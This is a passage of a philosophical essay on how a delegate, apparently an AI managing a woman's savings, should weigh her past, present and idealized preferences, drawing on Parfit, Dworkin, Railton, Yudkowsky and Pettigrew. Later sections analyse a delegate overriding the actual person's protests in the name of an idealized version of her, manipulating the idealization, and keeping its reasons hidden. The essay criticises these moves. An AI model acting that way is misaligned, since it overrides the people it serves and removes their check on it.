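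The man wants the transfusion equally in both versions and would regret it equally afterwards. Dworkin concludes that a plea cancels an earlier decision only when it is a fresh exercise of autonomy, which requires the capacity to direct one's own life. Psychiatric directives that people write before an episode of illness rely on a similar distinction. The test seems sensible, but B easily meets it, so she can cancel A's task whenever she likes. In Mara's case, the compromise therefore gives the same result as the present-stage rule.

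### Amended and inherited tasks

Even without cancelling the task, B could get most of what she wants by amending it. Suppose she tells the delegate to rent A's studio to a tenant on weekdays. If A remains the anchor, the delegate has to judge the request by A's values and may refuse it. If the anchor moves to whoever made the latest amendment, B can request a trivial change, such as a different colour of door, and then ask for the pension as the new originator. The delegate could leave the aim to A and the details to B, but someone would have to decide whether selling the studio and renting one by the hour changes the aim or only a detail.

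Tasks also produce further tasks. Fifteen years in, the delegate may need to hire an architect to finish the studio. A is presumably the originator of that task too, since it serves her project, so her authority extends to matters she never considered. One of Dworkin's conditions would limit this by requiring an actual past decision made with the present circumstances in mind. It isn't enough for others to argue that a choice would fit the person's earlier character, because then they would be shaping her life.

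Authority over a task can pass to a later stage if the original agreement provides for it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, points out that someone can promise to help "you, and all your later selves". If the delegate accepted A's task on those terms, B and C are parties to the agreement and could presumably release the delegate. If the delegate made the promise to A alone, perhaps nobody can release it once A is gone. Few people word their promises with this in mind. Parfit adds that people can't so easily make promises on behalf of their own later selves. On that view, a guardian who has changed a great deal in twenty years may no longer owe A anything, and it's unclear whether an AI assistant's replacement would.

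### The Russian nobleman

Parfit imagined a case in which even a person of sound mind may be unable to cancel an earlier decision. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise that she won't consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

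Parfit compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, however much you beg. Begging doesn't release the friend from the promise, because addiction impairs your judgment. But the nobleman's judgment isn't impaired, and most of us believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to them. So unless the wife takes his change of mind as proof of impaired judgment, she can keep refusing him only if he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit thinks she can reasonably see it this way. She may feel that she has obligations to two people, and that giving in would betray the young man she married.

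When Parfit retold the story in *Reasons and Persons*, the young man asked his wife to regard the older one as his "corrupted" later self, a word missing from the 1973 version. Both that word and the peasants' stake in the land encourage readers to take sides. Suppose instead that a young reactionary signs a document to keep the land from the peasants forever, makes his wife promise never to revoke it, and becomes a socialist at fifty. The promise is just as strong and his character changes just as much, but far fewer people would want her to refuse him when he asks her to revoke the document. Much of the sympathy for the young nobleman is probably sympathy for his cause, and that is no reason to give a stage authority merely because it began the task.

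Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the story breaks one of Parfit's own principles. If the older man has changed too much to release his wife from her promise, he has also changed too much to be bound by his younger self. Yet the young man gives away an inheritance that, on this way of counting, will belong to someone else. Beck also notes that the wife must have changed over what he takes to be twenty years, so she may no longer owe what her younger self promised. If the young husband no longer exists, she may even be his widow, and so have no power as a wife to revoke anything.

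The point about the widow is partly a joke, but the one about the inheritance is serious. A defender of Parfit could reply that people often give away property that others would otherwise have had, as they do in wills. But a will covers only what its writer owns, and the young nobleman doesn't own the land yet. Pettigrew presents Fernando's pension as a related case, but the younger Fernando earns at least some of that money. This gives him a much stronger claim to direct it than the young nobleman has to direct land that a later stage will receive.

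Beck's most useful objection for a delegate is that the husband has only partly changed. He has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, projects and traits, and the wife made her promise to the whole man. He therefore keeps some right to release her, and she keeps some duty to refuse. Beck says we can only guess whether the right and the duty cancel out.

The wife's refusal overrides the older man, but it isn't paternalistic, because she is acting for the younger man and not for the older man's good.

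### Margo and her earlier instructions

Dementia is a more common case, and the later stage may lack the capacity to cancel the earlier stage's instructions. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) retells an example that Dworkin introduced in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia. She happily looks at the same magazines for hours, enjoys brief moments with the people around her and eats heartily. Years earlier, she made it clear that she didn't want anyone to extend her life if she ever reached this condition. If she catches pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, should her doctors treat it?

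Dworkin thinks we respect people's decisions because autonomy lets each of us shape a life by our own values. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also respect decisions that people know to be against their interests, such as turning down treatment so that someone else can have it. That explanation would give little support to Margo's directive, since she wrote it about circumstances she had never experienced. On Dworkin's view, a directive about dementia expresses a judgment about what kind of life to have led as a whole, and others should follow it. He calls this precedent autonomy, and he accepts the consequence, which he describes as austere, that respecting a patient's autonomy can require refusing him treatment he now pleads for. Others may give in out of humanity, but doing so violates his autonomy.

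The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected in 1986 that a surrogate has to make the best decision for the patient who is there now. A doctor can't change Margo's past, so if her earlier wishes go unmet, that is unfortunate but beyond repair. Agnieszka Jaworska sets out Dworkin's reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are in making what one cares about a reality. It makes sense to look after a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake, but not to give an adult the dolls she wanted as a child. Margo's wish to avoid a life she found degrading is like the sailor's wish for his boat.

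This answers the claim that nobody can serve a past interest, but unlike a boat, Margo has present interests. She enjoys her days, and following the directive would end them. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, concludes that others should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser gives people's poor ability to predict what life with dementia will be like as one reason for limiting directives. That is a problem even on Dworkin's terms, because if the younger Margo imagined years of misery, she never made a decision about the contented life she has now. The objection is much weaker if she wrote "even if I seem happy". Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, also appeals to the duty to protect people living with disabilities, which applies however carefully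 someone worded the directive.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's argument but denies that dementia removes the relevant capacity as early as he supposes. He takes that capacity to combine holding values with working out how to act on them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care about her family or about helping others, while her short-term memory is too poor for her to do much about it. Dworkin would give authority to her earlier wishes, whereas Jaworska would follow her present values and have her surrogate do the planning she no longer can.

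This is convincing for such a patient, but it may not help Margo, who might only enjoy things without valuing them in Jaworska's sense. In later work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska argues that a patient's present interests should sometimes take priority even if the patient only enjoys things. A few years of senility can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life story, whereas Margo's interest in surviving is vital to her now. On that reasoning, she should get the antibiotics. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin requires less of the patient from the start. She thinks that controlling one's experience through one's own choices is a key part of what autonomy protects, and many people with severe dementia can still do that.

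Members of the public mostly favor following the patient's later wish, though less so when they imagine themselves as the patient. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues gave 1,445 Americans a story about someone who develops Alzheimer's disease and then a fatal but treatable illness, and who now wants the opposite of what they wanted when well. When the earlier wish was to refuse treatment, 78% of participants would treat a stranger and 77% their best friend, but only 59% would want treatment for themselves. People who thought the patient was still their "true self" were generally more likely to follow the later wish.

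These answers may partly reflect the patient's mood. In the stories, patients who wanted treatment were generally happy and those who refused it depressed, so participants could have been choosing what seemed best for the patient. But the patient's mood in each story was the same whether the patient was the participant, a friend or a stranger, so mood can't explain why participants gave their own earlier wishes more authority than a friend's or a stranger's.

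None of this gives A much authority over B. Even Dworkin, who defends the originating stage most strongly, lets any later stage that can direct her own life change the instruction. His view also depends on the patient remaining the same person. He believes she does, even in the most serious dementia, but he admits that many of his conclusions would fail if she didn't, because controlling someone else's treatment isn't autonomy. Pettigrew asks whether autonomy belongs to the whole person, in which case Margo's directive is a way of directing her own life, or to each stage, in which case it takes a choice away from someone who might have made it differently.

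### Does the originator's claim ever reach zero?

Declining connectedness is a reason for the originator's claim to weaken gradually. Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly give it less importance, "even, in extreme cases, none". He suggests that we may owe less help to a cousin than to a sister, and perhaps none to a very remote relative. Similarly, a convict may deserve less punishment if he has few mental links to himself at the time of the crime.

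This would weaken A's claim over the fund as Mara ages. Suppose the delegate counts the present stage's preference in full and the originator's in proportion to the connectedness between them. When Mara is B, A's preference counts for 0.5 × 6 = 3 against B's 2, so the fund stays in the studio. When she is C, A's preference counts for 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 against C's 6, so the delegate pays 0.5 to move the fund to the pension. The delegate compares only one pair of figures at each time, so the two-task cycle can't start. But the reversal still happens, one stage later than under the present-stage rule, and if the fund began as a pension, Mara still wastes two fees.

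As the connections between two stages weaken, the later stage's right to cancel the earlier one's instructions also weakens. That is why the nobleman's wife might think her promise to her husband is more binding after he changes. Anyone who argues that C is too weakly connected to A to cancel A's instruction has to explain why the same weak connection doesn't also free C from following it.

A also can't strengthen her claim just by announcing that C will or won't be her. The young nobleman tries something like this when he declares that he will cease to exist if he loses his ideals. In the other direction, the philosopher David DeGrazia suggests that a healthy person has more reason to care about her later, demented self if she sees that stage as a true part of her life story. Jaworska replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this kind of concern isn't optional. We can't acquire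 it by writing someone into our life story, whether that person is a stranger or a later self to whom we have no other tie.

If the earlier stage's claim came only from connectedness, it would end when the last link disappeared, or earlier if very weak links count for nothing. Several philosophers think the claim can last longer than that. Jeff McMahan holds that a healthy person and the same person in severe dementia have little reason for special concern about each other, but he would let the earlier wishes prevail in a case like Margo's, partly because he thinks the later patient has no strong interest in living on. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock go further, arguing that even if the earlier person no longer exists, she has something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person, much as people can decide what happens to their own corpse. That comparison is hard to accept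 when the patient still enjoys her magazines.

A will is a more plausible example of a claim that survives without any mental connection, since its writer is dead by the time it takes effect and we follow it because the property was theirs. So if A earned the money in the fund, her instruction might keep some force however little of her remains in C. An instruction to withhold C's medicine has no such support, because C's life isn't something A earned.

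## What goes wrong if an idealized, reflective version of the person sets the weights?

Under both rules so far, the weights are set by a stage that Mara actually lives through, even if that stage is mistaken. A may want a particular studio because she doesn't know that its roof is about to fall in. Margo may have refused treatment in advance because she imagined dementia as years of misery. A delegate could try to avoid such mistakes by anchoring on an idealized Mara who knows the relevant facts and has thought them through.

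### From Railton's advisor to Yudkowsky's Fred

Philosophers developed this idea mainly to explain what it means for something to be good for a person. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, wanted an explanation that fit with empirical science. He held that reasons for acting come from a person's own ends, so he couldn't appeal to ends that reason imposes on everyone. Instead, in a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he starts with an actual person and improves him. We give him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. Then we ask what he would want his ordinary self to want, if he were in the ordinary self's position. On Railton's view, the answer shows what is good for the ordinary self.

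The idealized person advises the actual one instead of following her own tastes. An idealized Mara who has heard every opera might love to spend the fund on opera tickets. But she knows the actual Mara would be bored, so she recommends something else.

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for individual desires. As Murphy (1999) quotes him, a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", or result from it. The therapy consists of confronting one's desires with the relevant information, which Loeb (1995) describes as roughly "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. The professor would already prefer the new job if not for one thing about him, and Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer it after the therapy.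 In the 1990s, Michael Smith gave the idealized self a wider role, arguing that we have reason to do whatever a fully rational version of ourselves would want us to do, and that fully rational people would converge on the same desires.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) adapted the idea for artificial intelligence, proposing that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but he is really acting out of hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the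 plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of Fred's extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky meant the proposal for humanity as a whole, and he argued against starting with separate individuals. Mara's delegate would borrow only his account of how to extrapolate one person.

### Should she replace Mara's preferences or only weigh them?

A delegate could use the idealized Mara in two ways. It could replace the actual stages' preferences with hers and do what she recommends, as Railton's account suggests. An AI designer who scores every outcome by one privileged reward function makes a similar choice. Alternatively, the delegate could keep the preferences of A, B and C and use the idealized Mara only to decide how much each counts.

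The difference matters most when the actual stages agree. Suppose A, B and C would all rather have the pension than give the fund to an opera house. If the idealized Mara only assigns weights, the delegate can't choose the opera house, because a weighted average of three preferences for the pension still favors the pension. If her preferences replace theirs, she can send the money to the opera house even though every actual stage of Mara prefers the pension.

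Using the idealized Mara only to assign weights therefore seems much safer, but the weighting formula needs a small change. It normally gives the anchor a connectedness of 1 to itself. If her connectedness to the three actual stages adds up to 1.1, her own preferences would get 1/2.1, or 48%, of the weight. She will never grow old or need a studio, so it's hard to see why she should have a share. The calculation below leaves her out and divides the weight among A, B and C.

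### The starting stage still decides

Anyone idealizing Mara must first choose which stage of her to start from. Yudkowsky writes that an extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", and Mara's current self changes. Suppose that an idealized version reached from A has a connectedness of 0.5 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to C, and that a version reached from C has a connectedness of 0.2 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.5 to C. Starting from A, the weighted difference is (0.5 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 6) / 1.1, or about +0.91.

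| Starting stage | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Studio minus pension | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 | +0.91 | studio |
| C | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.45 | −2.36 | pension |

Idealization brings the figures from the two ends of Mara's life closer together. Without it, they were +2.24 from A and −3.41 from C. But the idealized figures still have opposite signs, so the choice of starting stage determines the outcome.

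These connectedness figures are stipulated, and different ones could produce agreement. The version reached from A would also favour the pension if her connectedness to C were more than about 0.37, whereas A herself would have needed more than 0.83. So someone who thinks that reflection brings people closer to their own old age has some reason to hope that the starting stage won't matter. But full information doesn't guarantee that closeness, because the idealized Mara could know everything about C's life and still share few of C's values, as a biographer might with her subject.

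For some people, the starting stage matters far more than it does for Mara. Yudkowsky worries that if we extrapolated only from the minds of infants or people with Alzheimer's disease, the extrapolated minds might not even want what the rest of us would call rescue. He points out that the idea of growing into an adult comes from an infant's genes and parents and isn't in the infant's mind at six months. Similarly, a version of Margo extrapolated from her healthy years might uphold her refusal of treatment, while one extrapolated from her years of dementia might want only more magazines.

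### An anchor with almost no connection to Mara

The idealized Mara may also have little in common with any actual stage. Someone who remembers everything, understands all of science and has vividly imagined thousands of lives might have a thousand defining features and share only five with A, four with B and two with C. Her connectedness to them would then be 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002. The formula divides these figures by their total, so the weights are the same as before and the result is still +0.91. That result doesn't reflect how little she shares with the actual stages.

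The answer is also fragile. If she shared four features with C instead of two, the weighted difference would be −0.15 and the delegate would choose the pension, so two features out of a thousand would change how Mara spends her old age. With no shared features at all, the formula would divide zero by zero and give no weights.

This undermines the reason for using connectedness, which was that much of A survives in B. If hardly anything of A survives in the idealized Mara, it's unclear why her links to A, B and C should determine how much each counts.

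One solution is to idealize Mara only slightly, for example by telling A about the roof. This version of her would remain closely connected to A, but would therefore give nearly the same answer as A about the studio and the pension.

### Can Mara's higher-order preferences choose the starting stage?

Perhaps Mara already has an opinion about which version of herself should set the weights, since people have preferences about their own preferences. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and finds joking a waste of time, but wishes he valued seriousness slightly less. His friend Gail has the balance he would like, and he expects to become more like her if they spend more time together. Yudkowsky's "more the people we wished we were" relies on such wishes.

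This works well for Giang, whose higher-order preference is clear. It works less well for Mara, because A may be glad to be someone who would choose a studio over security, while C may be glad to have grown out of that. In his paper on autonomy, Pettigrew makes this objection using someone deciding whether to adopt a child, who prefers their child-free values before adopting but would prefer a parent's values afterwards. Since a person's selves can disagree in their higher-order preferences too, someone still has to choose whose to use.

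He also asks why higher-order preferences should take priority. If Giang's wish to be less serious conflicts with his love of seriousness, he could resolve it by dropping the wish. In Fred's case, most of us readily side with the higher-order preference, but that may be because we oppose murder. If Fred felt spontaneous kindness towards Steve but wished to be more ruthless, most of us would side with the kindness.

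A related proposal is to follow the person's "true self" and treat some preferences as coming from outside it. Pettigrew discusses this as a response to temptation, and it is plausible for the half hour on social media, which the person disowns both before and afterwards. But C never disowns her preference for the pension. Calling A the true Mara and C a distortion does what the Russian nobleman did when he declared his ideals essential to him. C could make the same claim about herself.

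### Why should the actual Mara listen?

Rosati (1995) describes theories like Railton's as attempts to lift us out of our limited perspectives and into a "bird's-eye perspective". She objects that a person would need very different capacities, and probably a different character, to take in that much information. It's then unclear why the resulting person's wishes should have any authority for the original person.

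The best reply starts from doubts people already have. In a passage quoted in *Ideal Decisions* (2005), Railton notes that when people wonder whether something they want is really good for them, they typically feel that they know too little or haven't thought clearly enough. An advisor who knows more and reasons better has what they feel they lack. If A is worried about the state of the building, for example, she has good reason to listen to someone who has seen the roof.

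This reply is convincing only for matters that A has doubts about, and she may have no doubt that painting is worthwhile. If the idealized Mara has lost interest in painting because she has mastered harder arts, A can accept that her idealized self knows more than she does and still see no reason to give up painting. Zhuang (2025) argues similarly that Railton's account either has trouble giving its conclusions any force for the individual or is circular. We could avoid the first problem by stipulating that the advisor recommends only what A has good reason to want, but that would rely on the notion the advisor was supposed to explain.

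How serious this is depends on a question that *Ideal Decisions* raises, which is whether something is good for a person because their idealized self would choose it, or whether their idealized self would choose it because it is good for them. If Mara's idealized self chooses things because they are good for Mara, the idealized versions reached from A and C should agree, since both are responding to the same facts. If they disagreed, at least one of them must have been badly idealized. But if her idealized self's choice is what makes something good, there is no independent fact to make the two versions agree. The rule would still work if Smith is right to expect rational people to converge, but there are no fully rational people on whom to test this.

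### Can one mind compare lives it has to live in turn?

David Sobel raised a different problem in 1994. To compare a life with the studio and a life with the pension, the advisor needs to know what each is like to live, and reading a description may not be enough. But she can't have both experiences fresh in her mind together. Some of A's pleasure in selling her first painting depends on never having sold one before. An advisor who has already lived through a hundred artistic careers can't feel that pleasure in the same way.

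She could live the lives one after another, forgetting each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted this would work either. Her character when she compares the lives would affect how she remembers them. If she is cautious, she may remember A's excitement mainly as recklessness. Recovering so many memories at once might also leave her too disturbed to advise anyone.

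A defender can fairly reply that ordinary people often make such comparisons. Adults compare childhood with middle age, and people who have been both poor and comfortable have useful things to say about each. Their judgments are imperfect but much better than guesses, and Mara's delegate needs only a reasonable comparison of two uses for a fund. A more ambitious reply replaces the single advisor with a panel whose members have each lived just one of the lives. This avoids combining incompatible experiences in one mind, but the panel members will disagree, and deciding how many votes each one gets is the same problem of weighting stages, only with better-informed stages.

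### Wanting what an informed person no longer needs

Anyone who defines a person's good by what they would want under different conditions risks committing the conditional fallacy, because changing the conditions can remove the need we were asking about. Mara knows nothing about pensions, so an evening class on them might do her a lot of good. If she were fully informed, she would already know everything the class covers and would not want to attend. So if her good were simply whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed, the class would be worthless to her.

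Railton's advisor avoids this. The informed Mara doesn't want the class for herself, but she can want A to take it, since she knows how little A knows. But the final clause of Railton's definition asks what the advisor would want if she were in the ordinary person's actual condition. If that means really being in A's condition, she loses the knowledge that qualified her to give advice. The clause probably makes more sense if she only imagines being in A's condition and keeps that knowledge.

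On that reading, Sobel suggested, the advisor might see A's life much as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that A would be better off dead. The best reply is to add that the advisor expects to take A's place, with A's abilities and capacity for enjoyment, and must choose for herself in that position. Then she has no reason to count A's limitations against A's life. The conditional fallacy therefore looks like a fault that careful wording can fix, unlike the problem of where to start.

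### How many choices does idealization need?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that someone has to choose many things besides the starting point. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who wants to be fully informed has to decide whether that includes reading it. The book would seem like brainwashing to her beforehand, but after reading it she would say that it had enlightened her. Reading the same books in a different order may also leave a person with different values.

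Carlsmith considers three ways to settle such choices. The first is to find a procedure that is best regardless of the person's views. Full information is his strongest candidate, but facts alone don't resolve a conflict between two things that someone values for their own sake. The second is to use whatever procedure the person already favours. But people are often torn about this too, and they can be wrong about it. For example, someone might happily agree to look at hypnotic images, and that would be a mistake. The third is to use the procedure that the person would favour if idealized, which is circular. A process that turned people into fanatics would pass this test, because the fanatics would approve of it.

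Even a good procedure needs a stopping point. If ten copies of Mara think about the fund for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for longer and check the first ten's work. Ordinary decisions have deadlines, but a process meant to define what is good for her has no obvious place to stop.

The most promising reply is to accept some vagueness. Plenty of people are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. Carlsmith grants that his many possible idealized selves might agree on a good deal, and he is confident that hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. Such agreement would help Mara's delegate, since every plausible version of her would avoid the studio with the collapsing roof and refuse to pay two fees to end up where she started. But the versions in the table disagree about the studio and the pension, which is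 the question the delegate has to answer. Carlsmith would treat idealized selves as possible advisors and let the actual person decide which to listen to.

### One idealization or several?

If the delegate idealizes Mara once and keeps the result, there is no reversal. A version reached from A prefers the studio by 0.91 and will still do so in thirty years. But this gives A lasting authority over the fund, as the originating-stage rule does, except that A is now better informed. B has the same complaint as before, because a version reached from her would have given a different answer.

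Repeating the process as Mara ages brings back the money pump, though it seems fairer. The delegate would pay the earlier fee of 0.5 to switch to the studio, for a gain of 0.91 from A, and pay it again to reverse the switch, for a later gain of 2.36 from C. A could have excused this as an unforeseen change of heart, but a fully informed advisor knows what the later version will recommend. She should therefore decline the first switch, as a sophisticated A would.

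The more serious risk of exploitation comes from whoever runs the process. Nobody can ask the idealized Mara what she thinks, so the delegate has to model her. An adviser who earns commission on pensions could start from C, present the facts about old age first, or stop as soon as the modelled Mara favours a pension. Each decision might look reasonable on its own. Suppose that a fifth of the defensible ways of idealizing A produce someone who favours the pension. If the adviser tries ten of them and the results are independent, he has an 89% chance of getting at least one such result.

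Yudkowsky recognizes a version of this risk. He admits that an AI's programmers would choose the starting point of the process, and he calls it gerrymandering to search through acceptable solutions for one that suits you. If the first attempt fails, he would allow programmers about three tries in all. Even three tries would give Mara's adviser a 49% chance of finding a solution that suits him. Making him commit to a method before he sees any results would help, as would having someone with no stake in the outcome run it, but neither would prevent honest mistakes. When a delegate misrepresents an idealized Mara, there is no document to check, as there usually is with an originating stage, and she cannot object that she never said any such thing, as the present Mara can under the present-stage rule.

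### When a protest counts as a sign of ignorance

The actual Mara can object, but this rule lets the delegate reply that she would agree if she knew more. The more she resists the advice, the more ignorant she appears, so her refusal seems to count for less. A delegate that overrides B for A's sake has to admit that B knows what she wants and isn't getting it, but a delegate acting for an idealized version of B can claim to be giving B what she wants, or would want if she understood. Overriding her on those grounds is paternalism in the plain sense, and the most severe kind that the rules considered so far allow.

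Yudkowsky takes the danger seriously when humans are the ones judging. We are bad at extrapolating other people's wishes and too ready to interfere "for their own good", so a friend should accept it if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. But Yudkowsky thinks that if a powerful genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred indignantly insisted, there would be little moral difference between that and shooting him. This may be right when the wish would kill Fred. But a studio won't kill Mara, and software that manages her money is probably more like a fallible friend than a genie.

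Mara's refusal is also evidence that the delegate has modelled her badly. Suppose the delegate is 90% sure that an idealized Mara would choose the pension. Mara would object to the pension 80% of the time if the model were wrong, and 30% of the time if it were right but she didn't know the facts. Her objection should lower the delegate's confidence to about 77%. If the delegate explained everything first, she might object only 10% of the time if the model were right, and still 80% of the time if it were wrong. An objection would then lower its confidence to about 53%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a delegate that could have explained the facts to her shouldn't dismiss her protest as uninformed.

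As a partial safeguard, Yudkowsky suggests giving our distant, wiser selves strong power to veto actions we would regret, but much less power to make us do things we can't understand. He later drops this from the core of his proposal because he worries that such rules would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design. That worry hardly applies to one woman's savings, but a veto would still favour whatever plan is already in place. If the fund starts as a pension, a delegate that blocks the studio has chosen the pension.

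### Making the actual person agree first

A stricter safeguard would let the delegate follow the idealized stage only when the actual person accepts that stage's reasons. In Yudkowsky's terms, an extrapolation is at short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, at medium distance if she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at long distance if she would find it incomprehensible. The collapsing roof is at short distance, so A would accept the advice and the delegate wouldn't be overriding her.

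Medium distance is harder, because if ten years of lessons would convince A that security matters more than art, the woman who finally agrees may no longer be A. Carlsmith's novel shows why her agreement wouldn't prove much, since people tend to approve of a process that has changed them. So Mara has to agree before the process changes her, and at that point she may reasonably refuse. A charter she writes in a calm, reflective period avoids some of this difficulty, because its author really existed and agreed to it.

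The requirement would also block some good advice. Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the outcome of an extrapolation and approve or reject it before the AI acts. But he notes that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of American life in 2000, including changes that most of us now see as moral progress, so a judge from 1800 might have rejected all of it. He also suspects that an AI would harm people by showing them its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies instead of asking an oracle. That may be a fair worry about a single system that guides all of humanity, but Mara would lose her only check on her delegate if it kept its reasons secret.

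On balance, the requirement seems worth its drawbacks. It stops a delegate from overruling Mara by appealing to an imagined version of her, and it keeps the most valuable part of idealization, the correction of mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes. But it also makes the rule close to the present-stage rule with better information. A will accept the case for a studio from a version of herself who started where she did, while B will reject that case once she understands it and ask for her pension back.

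## What goes wrong if all stages count equally?

Each rule so far lets one standpoint decide for Mara's whole life, and the stages that lose out can fairly object that theirs wasn't chosen. They have less to complain about under time-neutral aggregation, which gives A, B and C a third of the say each, whichever of them is alive at the time.

### Neutral about what?

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held that his feelings a year from now should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, provided he could forecast them equally well. John Rawls, who rejected utilitarianism, agreed, as Samuel Scheffler notes in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*. Most people accept at least part of this view. Parfit's example is that we shouldn't postpone a pain if we know that waiting will make it much worse.

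Later philosophers supplied arguments for counting all stages equally. Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), argued that a reason for acting doesn't lose its force because of its date, so someone who will need Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it today. David Brink argues that prudence can demand neutrality between times without demanding neutrality between people, because a person who gives something up now for a greater benefit later is compensated, while a person who gives it up for a stranger is not. Meghan Sullivan, in *Time Biases* (2018), argues that it is arbitrary to prefer one good to another merely because of its date, and she applies this to the past as well. Her claim about the past is harder to accept, since most people would rather learn that they had a long, painful operation yesterday than face a short one tomorrow.

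These arguments are about when good and bad things happen to a person. If a delegate schedules Mara's dental treatment, and every stage hates toothache equally, it shouldn't spare A a small pain by leaving C with a larger one. But A and C disagree about the studio, so weighting them equally also requires neutrality about whose preferences count. Someone can accept neutrality about timing without accepting this. A might care about C's pain as much as her own and still see no reason to give C's love of security equal weight. Brink's argument is also weaker here, because giving up the studio gets A a pension she doesn't want, whereas going to the dentist now saves her from something she dreads.

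The two kinds of neutrality can conflict. Suppose Mara can afford to travel round the world once and would enjoy it equally at any age, but at every stage of her life she would prefer the trip to happen while she is young. She should then go while young if the preferences of all stages count equally, even though neutrality about goods gives her no reason to hurry.

The best case for the second kind starts by treating a person as a group. Pettigrew describes himself as a collective of selves, in which the present one makes the decisions for a while and then hands that power to the next. In his book he compares this to a kidnapper's victims who have to take turns making decisions for the group. He thinks whoever has the power owes some consideration to the preferences of the others. That seems right, but it doesn't show that all selves should count equally, and Pettigrew himself gives the present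 self slightly more weight.

### Aneri's two careers

Pettigrew turns this picture into a theory of choice that treats beliefs and values differently. For beliefs, the person uses only her present ones, as long as they are rational. All her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none of them can complain if the present self has taken the evidence into account. Values have no shared target of this kind, and a self whose values the decision ignores does have a complaint. The theory therefore averages the selves' utilities:

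V(a) = Σₛ P(s) · Σᵢ αᵢ · uᵢ(a,s)

Here P(s) is the present self's probability for outcome s if she chooses option a, uᵢ(a,s) is how much self i values that outcome, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The weights may differ between outcomes.

Aneri is choosing between the police and conservation work. She currently rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she chooses conservation, her ratings won't change, but if she joins the police, she will come to rate police work at 10. Suppose she ignores her past and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α. Police work is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation is worth 5, so under this theory she should join the police if α is below 5/7. Equal weights put α at 1/2, which gives police work 6.5. If she also counts a past self who shares her present values, police work falls to 5.33, which is still above 5. Equal weights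 therefore favor the police, even though her past and present selves both prefer conservation and the future self who prefers police work will exist only if she joins.

Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection, because under equal weights, people so often should adapt their values to their circumstances. Suppose a woman rates life in her unjust society at 2. She could campaign for reforms that would raise the rating to 4 for all her selves, or she could learn to love the society as it is and come to rate it at 10. If her past, present and future selves count equally, the campaign scores 4 and learning to love the society scores (2 + 2 + 10) / 3, or about 4.67. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as a love of oppression. This would block the worst cases, but Aneri's future values are permissible, and many people would still say that she had sold out.

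Pettigrew therefore suggests that a self should count for more the closer its values are to those of the present self, at least on the matters at stake. He thinks this handles the case of Fernando well, whose retired self will want to keep the money he now wants to give to charity. If weights depended only on shared memories, the retired Fernando would always prevail by wanting the money badly enough. If they depend on closeness of values, a more extreme wish also reduces his weight, and Pettigrew expects the two effects to balance out. But that happens only if the weight shrinks at least as fast as the wish grows, and closeness of values doesn't guarantee this.

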